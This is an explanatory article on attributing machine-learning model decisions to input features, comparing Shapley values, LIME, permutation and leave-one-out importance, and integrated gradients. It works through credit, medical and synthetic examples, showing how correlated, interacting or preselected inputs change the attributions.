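# Attributing AI Decisions to Input Features When Inputs Are Correlated, Interact or Have Been Preselected

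## What does it mean to attribute a decision to an input?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A feature is one input to the model, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt, and an attribution is a number representing how much that feature contributed to the output. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and lenders, doctors and auditors use them to justify or question individual decisions. The numbers are easy to misread, mainly when inputs carry overlapping information, when the output depends on combinations of inputs, or when people have chosen beforehand which features or cases to examine.

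Credit is a natural example because the law already requires something like an attribution. In the United States, a lender who turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that this duty also applies when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on it, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the circular only interpreted.

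Suppose a lender's model f scores applicants out of 100 on two features, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 55. Everyone starts at 80. A low income lowers the score by 20 points, a missed payment in the past year lowers it by 10, and having both lowers it by a further 20. One applicant has both and scores 30. Why did the lender refuse this applicant?

If the model only added up points, attributing its decision would be simple arithmetic. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the standard definition of a feature's attribution in a linear model as the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. But the further 20 points belong to neither feature alone, so somebody has to decide how to divide them.

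### Removing a feature

Many methods attribute a decision to input features by removing a feature and recording how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods work this way, including several of the most widely used. They define each method by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure (such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise the results as one score per feature.

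Removal is less simple than it sounds, because a model with a slot for income will not usually run with the slot empty. In practice to remove a feature is to replace it, with a zero, a neutral default, or values taken from other people. Those other people are the background data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP family of methods, average the model's output over the replacement values. This gives the value function, the output one would expect on knowing only the features in a set S:

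$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

Here x is the applicant under study and X is a random person from the background data. Researchers disagree about whether the replacement values should depend on the features that stay known. The choice matters only when the inputs are correlated.

In the credit example, suppose the background data contain four equally common kinds of applicant: those with neither a low income nor a missed payment (score 80), those with only a missed payment (70), those with only a low income (60), and those with both (30). Income and missed payments are then independent. If we know nothing about the applicant, the expected score is the average of all four, so v(∅) = 60. If we know only that the applicant has a low income, the score is equally likely to be 60 or 30, so v(income) = 45. If we know only about the missed payment, it is equally likely to be 70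 or 30, so v(payment) = 50. If we know both, the expected score is the applicant's actual score, 30.

### The Shapley value

This applicant scores 30 points below the average applicant. Taking income into account first lowers the expected score from 60 to 45, and then taking the missed payment into account lowers it to 30, so each feature accounts for −15. In the opposite order, the missed payment accounts for −10 and income for −20. There is no reason in the model to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contributions across the two. Income gets −17.5 and the missed payment −12.5, which add up to the full difference of −30.

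For any number of features n, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and |S| the number of features in S. The bracket is what i adds to a set S already in place. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i; with two features it is one half each time.

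The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a game among the players. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first applying it to model predictions, in 2010. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so programs usually estimate the values from samples.

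Part of the formula's appeal is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if its contribution grows or stays the same in every context. The theorem fixes the sharing rule only after someone has chosen v, and several choices of v are defensible, so it doesn't prove that Shapley values are the one correct explanation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) studies three ways of applying the Shapley value to models.

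### Four other methods

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple one. For a text, it deletes words at random, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. If the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random sampling of copies also adds noise. Lundberg and Lee found that this kind of regression returns Shapley values under one particular weighting of the copies, but LIME's weighting was chosen heuristically and does not produce them.

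Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become across a whole dataset after shuffling the values of one feature, for example by giving each applicant another applicant's income. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the result as a ratio, the model's loss with the feature shuffled divided by its loss without shuffling. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy. Unlike the Shapley calculation above, permutation importance requires the true outcomes, in this case whether each applicant repaid.

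Leave-one-out importance is the loss in output or accuracy from removing one feature and keeping all the others. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposes a version called LOCO (leave one covariate out), in which the analyst retrains the model without the feature and compares the two models' errors on new cases. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that LOCO measures what each feature adds when all the others are already present, so it can miss the value of a group. If a model has two near-copies of income, dropping either one barely increases its error. A local form keeps the model as it is and replaces the feature's value with background values. Oh (2026) uses this form as one of the building blocks in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*. In the credit example, it gives −20 for income and −15 for the missed payment. These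 add up to 35 points when there are only 30 to explain, because the joint penalty is counted under both features.

Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suits neural networks, for which a computer can readily find the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. The gradient at the input itself is a poor guide. If an output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x made all the difference. So the method starts from a baseline x′ (for images, often a black picture) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

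$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores also sum to the change in output, but they need not match the Shapley values. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to x₁. A Shapley calculation that switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual one gives each feature half, because the minimum rises only once both have been switched. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

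### One decision or the whole model

The Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients above are local: they concern one decision. Permutation importance and LOCO, as usually computed, are global and concern behaviour over a dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature may matter a great deal overall and hardly at all in a given case, or the other way round. Local scores also vary between cases. Even in the two-feature credit model, the local score for a missed payment is −12.5 points for the refused applicant but −7.5 for an applicant with a high income. A common global summary averages the sizes of the local scores over all applicants, which here gives 15 for income and 10 for payment history, although no actual applicant has either score.

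### The model and the world

An attribution of this kind describes f rather than borrowers, so low income would still receive −17.5 even if income were unrelated to who repays.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. They then used LIME to explain its decisions and found words like "Posting" and "Host" among the main grounds. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This finding was correct and very useful as a description of the classifier, because it exposed a defect that was not apparent from the test accuracy, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about atheists.

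US credit rules require the first sort of finding. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must disclose the factors that its system actually scored. In the commentary's example, the lender must name the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even if its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant.

A feature's absence from a model also doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant in the world. Fisher and colleagues stress that many different models may predict about equally well, and one of them may depend heavily on a feature that another ignores. They therefore speak of "model reliance" instead of importance, and propose computing the range of reliance across all well-performing models in a class, in the hope that the range reflects the prediction problem and not one analyst's choices. LOCO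 also concerns the prediction problem more than a particular model. Because it retrains the model without the feature, it measures how well one could predict without it, which may be very different from how the deployed model uses it. Even so, a feature that helps predict an outcome need not cause it.

### Correlation and interaction

Two features are correlated, in the broad sense of any statistical dependence, when one carries information about the other. They interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Correlation is therefore a property of the data and interaction a property of the function, though people often confuse them.

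Butler and colleagues illustrate interaction with f = 3x₁x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output when x₂ is 1 and nothing when x₂ is 0. This holds however x₁ and x₂ are related in the data. For one of their tests, they drew eight inputs independently and passed them through a function with many products, so the inputs interacted heavily with no built-in correlation, as in the credit model above.

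Inputs can be correlated without interacting. A scorecard might give one point per $1,000 of income and two points per year in the current job. People who stay in a job tend to earn more, so the two inputs are correlated. They don't interact, because another $1,000 of income adds one point however long the applicant has been in the job.

Lundberg and Lee observe that the order in which features enter can affect their attributions if the model is non-linear or the inputs depend on each other. In the credit model, the order matters because of the joint penalty. In the scorecard, it matters only if one estimates the unknown job tenure from the known income. Income, when it enters first, is then assigned part of the effect of the tenure it predicts. Oh adds that when features interact, a single number per feature does not show how much of a feature's effect depends on the others.

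### What gets selected

Selection bias is error caused by choosing features or cases in a way related to the result. It can enter an analysis at two points.

An attribution covers a list of features, which may be shortened along the way. LIME picks a fixed number of words before estimating their weights. The commentary on refusal notices advises lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender with thirty scored factors has to cut the list. When the data has many features, Oh ranks them all by an interaction score that takes little compute, then examines pairs only among the top twelve. Under this two-stage screening, pairs that include the thirteenth feature are not examined.

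The other is the set of cases. An analyst may explain only some decisions (Ribeiro and colleagues have a procedure for picking representative ones), and for every method that uses background data, someone must choose whom to include in it. The CFPB's commentary accepts two comparison groups for finding the reasons behind a refusal: all applicants, or those at or just above the pass mark. Its methods compare points factor by factor, but the same choice arises for Shapley values, and in the credit example it changes which input has the larger attribution. When the comparison group is all applicants, income gets −17.5 and the missed payment −12.5. The applicants who passed most narrowly are those with a low income and no missed payment, who score 60 points. When they are the comparison group, income gets zero and the missed payment gets the full −30. The model, the applicant and the comparison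 group's average score of 60 are the same in both cases.

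## What should replace a feature when the inputs are correlated?

In the credit model above, income and missed payments were independent, so it made no difference whether the replacement values depended on the known feature. Most real inputs are correlated. For example, applicants with high incomes tend to have more savings, longer job histories and newer cars. To remove income from an applicant's file while keeping the savings, we could draw a replacement income from all applicants, which is marginal replacement, or only from applicants with similar savings, which is conditional replacement. Many papers call the first method interventional and the second observational.

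### A feature that the model ignores

The difference is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation ρ = 0.9. We want to explain why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 0.

Three of the four values in the Shapley calculation are the same either way: v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1 and v(1,2) = 1. Only v(2), the expected output when we know X₂ and have removed X₁, depends on the replacement. Under marginal replacement we draw X₁ from all cases, where it averages 0. Under conditional replacement we draw it from cases with X₂ = 1, where it averages 0.9. The scores are

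$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2)-v(2)] = 1-\tfrac12 v(2)$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[v(2)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2)-v(1)] = \tfrac12 v(2)$$

So marginal replacement gives scores of 1 and 0, while conditional replacement gives 0.55 and 0.45, assigning almost half the credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

It helps to run the same calculation on two other models, one that averages the features and one that uses only X₂. All three output 1 at (1, 1).

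| Model | Marginal scores for X₁ and X₂ | Conditional scores for X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = X₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| f = (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| f = X₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

Marginal replacement gives the three models completely different scores, while conditional replacement gives them nearly the same scores. The models also behave much alike on real data, because X₁ and X₂ are rarely far apart, so the similar scores may not be a defect. Whether the scores should differ depends on what we want to know.

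### The case for marginal replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their method approximated them with marginal expectations by assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers saw the approximation as a weakness and tried to improve on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal expectations are the right ones to use.

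Their argument separates an applicant's actual income from the number that someone enters into the program. In the world, income and savings may influence each other or share a cause, and working out which is difficult. Inside the computer there is nothing to work out. The inputs cause the output, and an engineer can change one input while leaving the rest alone. In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to chosen values by hand. If the remaining inputs R keep varying as they normally do, the expected output is

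$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x_S, X_R)\,]$$

The right-hand side is marginal replacement. Setting the inputs in S cuts their links to the other inputs but leaves the links among those other inputs intact. So if we remove both savings and house value, we should take both replacement values from the same person.

Janzing and colleagues give a more extreme version of the example above. Two binary features always have the same value, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average, and conditional replacement gives each feature a quarter of a point, even though the model doesn't use the second.

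Giving credit to X₂ seems to contradict the uniqueness theorem, which requires a missing feature to get zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that this requirement applies to the game v, not the model f. Under conditional replacement, learning X₂ changes v because X₂ helps to predict X₁, even though changing X₂ never changes f. The Shapley axioms therefore cannot show that conditional replacement is the right choice.

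I think this argument is decisive in the case of a refused applicant, and American rules on refusal notices support it. They require lenders to name the factors the system actually scored, so a notice citing X₂, which the system did not score, would be false.

### Inputs that never occur

Marginal replacement can combine correlated features in unrealistic ways and so force the model to extrapolate, an objection for which Oh cites Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021). For example, it might give an applicant a very high income but the savings of someone with a very low income.

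In the normal example, about 95% of real cases with X₁ = 1 have an X₂ between 0.03 and 1.77. If we keep X₁ = 1 and draw X₂ from the whole population, 55% of the draws fall outside that range.

The strange combinations do no harm for f = X₁, because the model ignores X₂. But a flexible model has had almost no training data in those regions, so its outputs there are more or less accidental. Suppose a second model g is identical to f except that it adds 10 whenever X₁ exceeds X₂ by more than 2. Only about four real cases in a million meet that condition. The two models give the same output at (1, 1) and in practically every other real case. However, marginal replacement often pairs X₁ = 1 with an X₂ below −1, which triggers the extra 10 points. The scores for X₁ and X₂ are then about 1.79 and −0.79 for g, compared with 1 and 0 for f. Conditional replacement gives g the same scores as f, 0.55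 and 0.45.

As a function, g does depend on X₂, so a defender of marginal replacement can reply that the scores correctly reflect this. They are still an odd explanation of the decision at (1, 1), because a rule that applies to almost nobody has changed both scores by 0.79.

### The case for conditional replacement

Conditional replacement keeps to combinations that occur. Its best-known advocates are Aas, Jullum and Løland, who in 2019 proposed ways of computing SHAP values for dependent features, and Frye and colleagues, who object that marginal replacement evaluates the model on impossible data points. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe both proposals and set them against Janzing's. (Lundberg is one of the paper's authors.)

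The positive argument for conditional replacement is that its scores measure information. Here, v(S) is the estimate of the model's output with the smallest expected squared error, given only the features in S. A score of 0.45 for X₂ then means that learning X₂ moves this estimate by 0.45, averaged over the two orders of learning the features. A score of zero would mislead someone who wants to know what the output reveals about X₂.

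Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal replacement gave body mass index no importance. Conditional replacement gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional replacement could likewise help detect bias when a model has no access to a sensitive feature but reconstructs it from others. They add that other methods can also find such proxies, including plain correlation analysis.

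The same experiment also shows that the method's scores depend, uncomfortably, on which columns the analyst lists, including columns that the model never receives. Adding body mass index to the list of features to explain lowered the other features' scores, although the model had not changed. If we listed X₁ together with nine exact copies of it, each would get a tenth of the credit, and a reader might conclude that no single feature mattered much.

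Correlation can also hide real differences between features that the model uses. One of Chen and colleagues' simulations explains the output of the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.99, the conditional scores are 1, 2.495 and 2.505, so x₂ and x₃ score almost the same even though x₃'s coefficient is 50% larger.

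Conditional replacement also requires estimating the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones, for every set of kept features. With more than a few detailed features, there may be no real cases that match the applicant on all the known ones. Aas and colleagues therefore sample from a fitted normal distribution, a Gaussian copula (which allows each feature its own distribution shape) or an empirical approximation. Frye and colleagues train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the data. Each of these is a second model with its own errors. In the two-feature example, the score of X₂ is ρ/2, so an analyst who estimated the correlation as 0.7 instead of 0.9 would report 0.35 for X₂ instead of 0.45, and testing f would not reveal the error.

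### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues propose choosing the replacement according to what one wants to learn. They recommend marginal replacement, which they call "true to the model", for learning about a particular model, and conditional replacement, which is "true to the data", for learning about the process that produced the data. They tested each recommendation once.

For the model, they used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten of them, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. I would not put much weight on this result, because the test measures nearly the same thing as the score. In a linear model,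 a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so this is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment does show that the difference is large on real loan data, but not that an applicant could follow the advice, since a person who raised their income would probably change several correlated inputs at once.

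One experiment used real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random out of 1,000, plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal scores, at each position in the list. The Lasso may have kept the wrong gene from a group, in which case conditional scores give some of that gene's credit to the right one.

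I find another result from the same experiment more useful. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, the marginal scores also recovered more true genes. So an analyst who wants to learn about the world can get some of the benefit by fitting a different model, without estimating any conditional distribution. An auditor can't do this, because they have to explain the model the lender actually uses.

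Choosing a replacement method to suit the purpose is sensible, but the label "true to the data" overstates what conditional replacement achieves. Conditional replacement spreads credit according to statistical association, which is a poor guide to what matters in the world even when the model predicts perfectly.

### Suppressors

Suppose a hospital wants to predict Y, the severity of a patient's illness, from two instruments. The first records the severity plus electrical noise, X₁ = Y + N, and the second records only the noise, X₂ = N. If Y and N are independent standard normals, the best model is f = X₁ − X₂, which equals Y exactly. X₂ carries no information about Y on its own, but the model must include it to remove the noise from X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

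Take a patient with readings (0, 1), whose severity is therefore −1. The average output is 0.

Under marginal replacement, the expected output starts at 0. Learning that X₁ = 0 leaves it unchanged, and learning that X₂ = 1 lowers it by 1, regardless of which we learn first. The scores are therefore 0 for X₁ and −1 for X₂, which attributes the entire result to the noise reading, X₂.

Under conditional replacement, knowing only that X₁ = 0 or only that X₂ = 1 leaves a patient's expected severity at 0. Knowing both readings determines that the severity is −1, which the Shapley formula splits evenly, giving −0.5 to each.

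The marginal answer explains the model's output correctly. The main instrument showed an average value, and the output fell below average because the model subtracted the noise reading. But the marginal and conditional answers are both wrong about illness, since they suggest that electrical noise goes with milder disease. Switching from marginal to conditional replacement only halves this error.

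The mistake arises because severity and noise both cause X₁, which makes X₁ a collider. Severity and noise are independent until we hold X₁ fixed. If X₁ is 0 and the noise is 1, for example, the severity must be −1. This association is called collider bias, and choosing which cases to examine can also produce it.

### Using a causal graph

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to remove collider bias by adding knowledge of what causes what. Their running example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, so at any given glucose reading, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrates. With ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates therefore counts as evidence against diabetes, but this doesn't mean that it prevents the disease.

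An ordinary Shapley calculation for predicting Y measures how much the expected value of Y moves when we learn feature X_j, having already observed a set of other features S. Martin and Haufe keep the observation of X_j but set the other features by hand:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_j, do(S)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(S)\,]$$

They then average this over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. The calculation needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Setting a variable by hand means deleting the arrows that lead into it, because its usual causes no longer control it. So setting a collider by hand can't create an association between its causes.

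We can try this on the two instruments. The noise reading X₂ alone gives no information about severity. If we set X₁ to 0 by hand, it no longer depends on the patient, so learning X₂ still gives no information about severity, and X₂ gets a score of zero. The X₁ reading of 0 is also uninformative alone. But if we set the noise to 1 and then observe an X₁ reading of 0, the severity must be −1. Averaging 0 and −1 gives X₁ a score of −0.5.

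These scores add up to −0.5, although the prediction is one point below average. The method's contributions need not sum to the output, and that property is one of the main reasons people use Shapley values. But Martin and Haufe prove that the method assigns zero to any feature that the causal graph implies is independent of the outcome.

Martin and Haufe reject setting X_j by hand as well, because many useful features are effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises blood glucose, but changing a glucose reading does not give anyone diabetes, so if every feature were set by hand, neither glucose nor breakfast would get any score. They also reject scoring each feature alone, which avoids colliders but misses features that are informative only in combination.

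They tested the method in three ways:

- They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and looked at how the coefficient of one feature changed when they took a second feature into account. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its single-feature value, and setting it by hand left the coefficient where it was. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data here, which was possible because the systems were linear with noise that was not normally distributed.
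- In a simulated diabetes dataset with blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index count against diabetes. The new scores made it count in favour, as medical knowledge says it should.
- In real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, they predicted the level of one from the others. Two proteins had ordinary scores that conflicted with their single-feature association with the target, and the new scores conflicted less.

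The protein result is the weakest of these. The correct scores are unknown, so the comparison is with single-feature importance, which Martin and Haufe themselves consider insufficient.

The method also requires the analyst to know the causal graph, or to have the special kind of data from which an algorithm can infer it, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes. Each feature must have a fixed meaning, which a pixel in a photograph does not have. The exact version is feasible only for small problems, because the analyst must fit two predictive models for every feature and every set of other features.

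Even when all of this holds, the scores describe how features relate to the outcome Y, not how a deployed model behaves. cc-Shapley gives the noise reading a score of zero, but f = X₁ − X₂ subtracts that reading in every prediction, so a faulty noise sensor would corrupt them all. An engineer looking for that fault needs the marginal score of −1.

Other methods use a causal graph for nearly the opposite purpose, to credit features the model never reads. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) focuses on gene regulation, where a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) controls a target gene and the model may respond only to the target gene. The method is a version of integrated gradients in which changing a cause also changes its effects. It divides the change in output into each feature's direct contribution and its indirect contribution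 through the features it influences.

For f = X₁ with the correlation of 0.9, the attributions at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) depend on which input causes the other. If X₂ causes X₁, then X₂ gets 0.9 and X₁ gets the remaining 0.1. If X₁ causes X₂, then X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets nothing. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 look the same in either case, so we cannot tell from the data which answer is right.

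Michiels and colleagues report that on simulated data their method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values, an earlier method that also needs a graph, and ran in minutes rather than hours. In that benchmark they gave both methods the true causal mechanisms, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. They also report that their method recovered the driving transcription factors better than existing methods did in simulated cells, and produced better rankings than two standard methods in real cells, where they had only an approximate graph.

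### Leave-one-out importance shrinks

Correlation affects leave-one-out importance differently. No unused feature gains credit, but features that the model needs can lose nearly all of theirs.

Suppose the outcome is Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus independent noise, with the same standard normal features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that LOCO, the version that retrains the model without the feature, measures the following quantity under squared-error loss:

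$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\;\big|\;X_{-j}\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j. The formula says how much the best prediction still varies once we know everything except feature j. In the linear case, the only part of X₁ that still varies is the part that X₂ can't predict, and its variance is 1 − ρ². Therefore

$$\psi_1 = \beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

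At ρ = 0.9 the score is 19% of what it would be with independent features, and at ρ = 0.99 it is 2%. If ρ = 0.9 and both coefficients are 1, the features together explain a variance of 3.8, but their leave-one-out scores are 0.19 each and add up to only a tenth of that variance.

Ordinary permutation importance does not shrink in this way. Shuffling X₁ across the whole dataset raises the squared error of the best model by 2β₁² whatever the correlation, but only because it creates the unrealistic combinations discussed above. If we draw the shuffled values conditionally on the other features, the increase becomes 2β₁²(1 − ρ²), which does shrink as the correlation strengthens. Du and colleagues prove that, in general, conditional permutation importance multiplied by the conventional factor of one half measures the same quantity as LOCO.

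A score of 0.19 is the right number for a lender deciding whether to stop paying for a data source, because the other feature will make up for most of the loss. It is misleading if read as the amount of predictive information the feature carries.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated version of LOCO computes what a feature's score would be if the feature were independent of the others but the relation between features and outcome stayed the same. In the linear model, this restores the score to the full β₁². However, the method has to evaluate predictions at combinations of features that rarely or never occur, which brings back the extrapolation problem. It also takes a lot of computation. In a comparison of methods, Du and colleagues list it as requiring retrained models, simulated features and repeated sampling.

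Their own proposal, disentangled feature importance, avoids retraining. It first transforms the correlated features into independent ones using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It then measures the importance of each independent feature and passes that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each responds to changes in the independent ones. For linear models with normally distributed features, this divides the explained variance in the way Genizi published in 1993. With both coefficients equal to 1, each feature gets 1.9, which adds up to the full 3.8.

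If the outcome is Y = X₁, Genizi's formula gives 0.595 of the credit to X₁ and 0.405 to X₂, even though X₂ adds nothing to the prediction once we know X₁. Conditional replacement gave a similar result. Du and colleagues accept this split because they want to know which measurements carry the predictive signal, and X₂ carries most of it. They warn against using the scores to choose features. The scores also depend on how the analyst sets up the transformation, and they estimate the relation between features and outcome in the population, which may differ from what a particular deployed model has learned. The evidence so far consists of simulations and one analysis of HIV-1 resistance to neutralising antibodies.

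### How large are the effects in practice?

To compare the two kinds of replacement, Oh ranked features for the same decisions under each. He used random forests on six real datasets and took 20 decisions from each dataset. He ranked the features by his own local leave-one-out score, not SHAP. For conditional replacement, he drew values from the 20, 50 or 200 training cases closest to the one under study, measuring closeness on the two features most correlated with the feature he was removing.

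Oh measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. τ ranged from 0.47 for California house prices to 0.82 for medical insurance costs. If there are no ties, about a quarter of all feature pairs swap order at 0.47, and about one in eleven do at 0.82. The average overlap between the top three features ranged from 50% to 93%. The biggest changes affected strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. The nearest-neighbour method matches on only two features, so it is a rough form of conditional replacement, and a stricter form might agree less with marginal replacement. These figures measure disagreement between two definitions, so they can't show that either ranking is wrong. He keeps marginal replacement as his default and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

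Counting errors requires data with a known answer. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. Most of the correlations were modest, with a median size of about 0.20, and a smaller number were strong, a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They repeated everything 500 times and compared the resulting rankings with the true weights for the top ten features.

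The rank agreement was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. If a random forest relied on X₂ where the true process used X₁, a faithful explanation of the forest would count as a failure. The results do show that reading such rankings as facts about the world is risky even at ordinary levels of correlation.

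In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) partly separated the two explanations. They built artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 grid cells and defined an outcome as a sum of separate nonlinear functions, one per cell, so that each cell's true contribution was known. They made nine versions with increasingly strong correlations between cells. For each version, they trained ten neural networks at each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps), for a total of 360 networks. They then explained the networks with SHAP and two gradient-based methods.

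With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between attributions and true contributions, and at first raised it, possibly because smoother maps are easier to learn from. But agreement varied much more from the sixth of the nine versions on, so more individual explanations were badly off. With a million training maps, the attributions matched the true contributions almost perfectly at every level of correlation.

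Krell and colleagues also checked the attributions against the networks by replacing grid cells and seeing whether the output changed as much as the scores implied. Correlation had little effect on these checks. They infer that the attribution methods still described the networks about as well as before, and that the networks had learned different functions that predicted equally well. Those differences would make the attributions unstable whatever replacement values were used. The checks are imperfect, since replacing cells also produces maps that would not occur. Still, the result suggests that more training data can help where a better explanation method would not.

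Both studies also recommend explaining groups of correlated features instead of single ones. Krell and colleagues found that attributions for blocks of neighbouring cells agreed substantially better with the true contributions. In the example f = X₁, the pair gets a score of 1 under both marginal and conditional replacement, so there is no need to decide how to divide it between the two features. Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated variables, defining meaningful groups can become a research project of its own.

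## Why can one score per feature not describe decisions that depend on combinations?

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose both bits are fair and independent, and we want to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 0). The average output is 0.5. Learning either bit alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ. Learning both raises the expected output to 1. So whichever bit is learned first contributes 0, and the other contributes 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each bit a Shapley value of 0.25.

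A model that outputs the average of x₁ and 1 − x₂ gets the same scores as exclusive-or at (1, 0). Both models output 1 there, both have an average output of 0.5, and each bit gets 0.25. But changing the first bit from 1 to 0 always lowers the averaging model's output by 0.5, while in exclusive-or the same change lowers the output by 1 when the second bit is 0 and raises it by 1 when the second bit is 1. Butler, Feng and Djurić warn that nobody can detect an interaction from such attributions alone.

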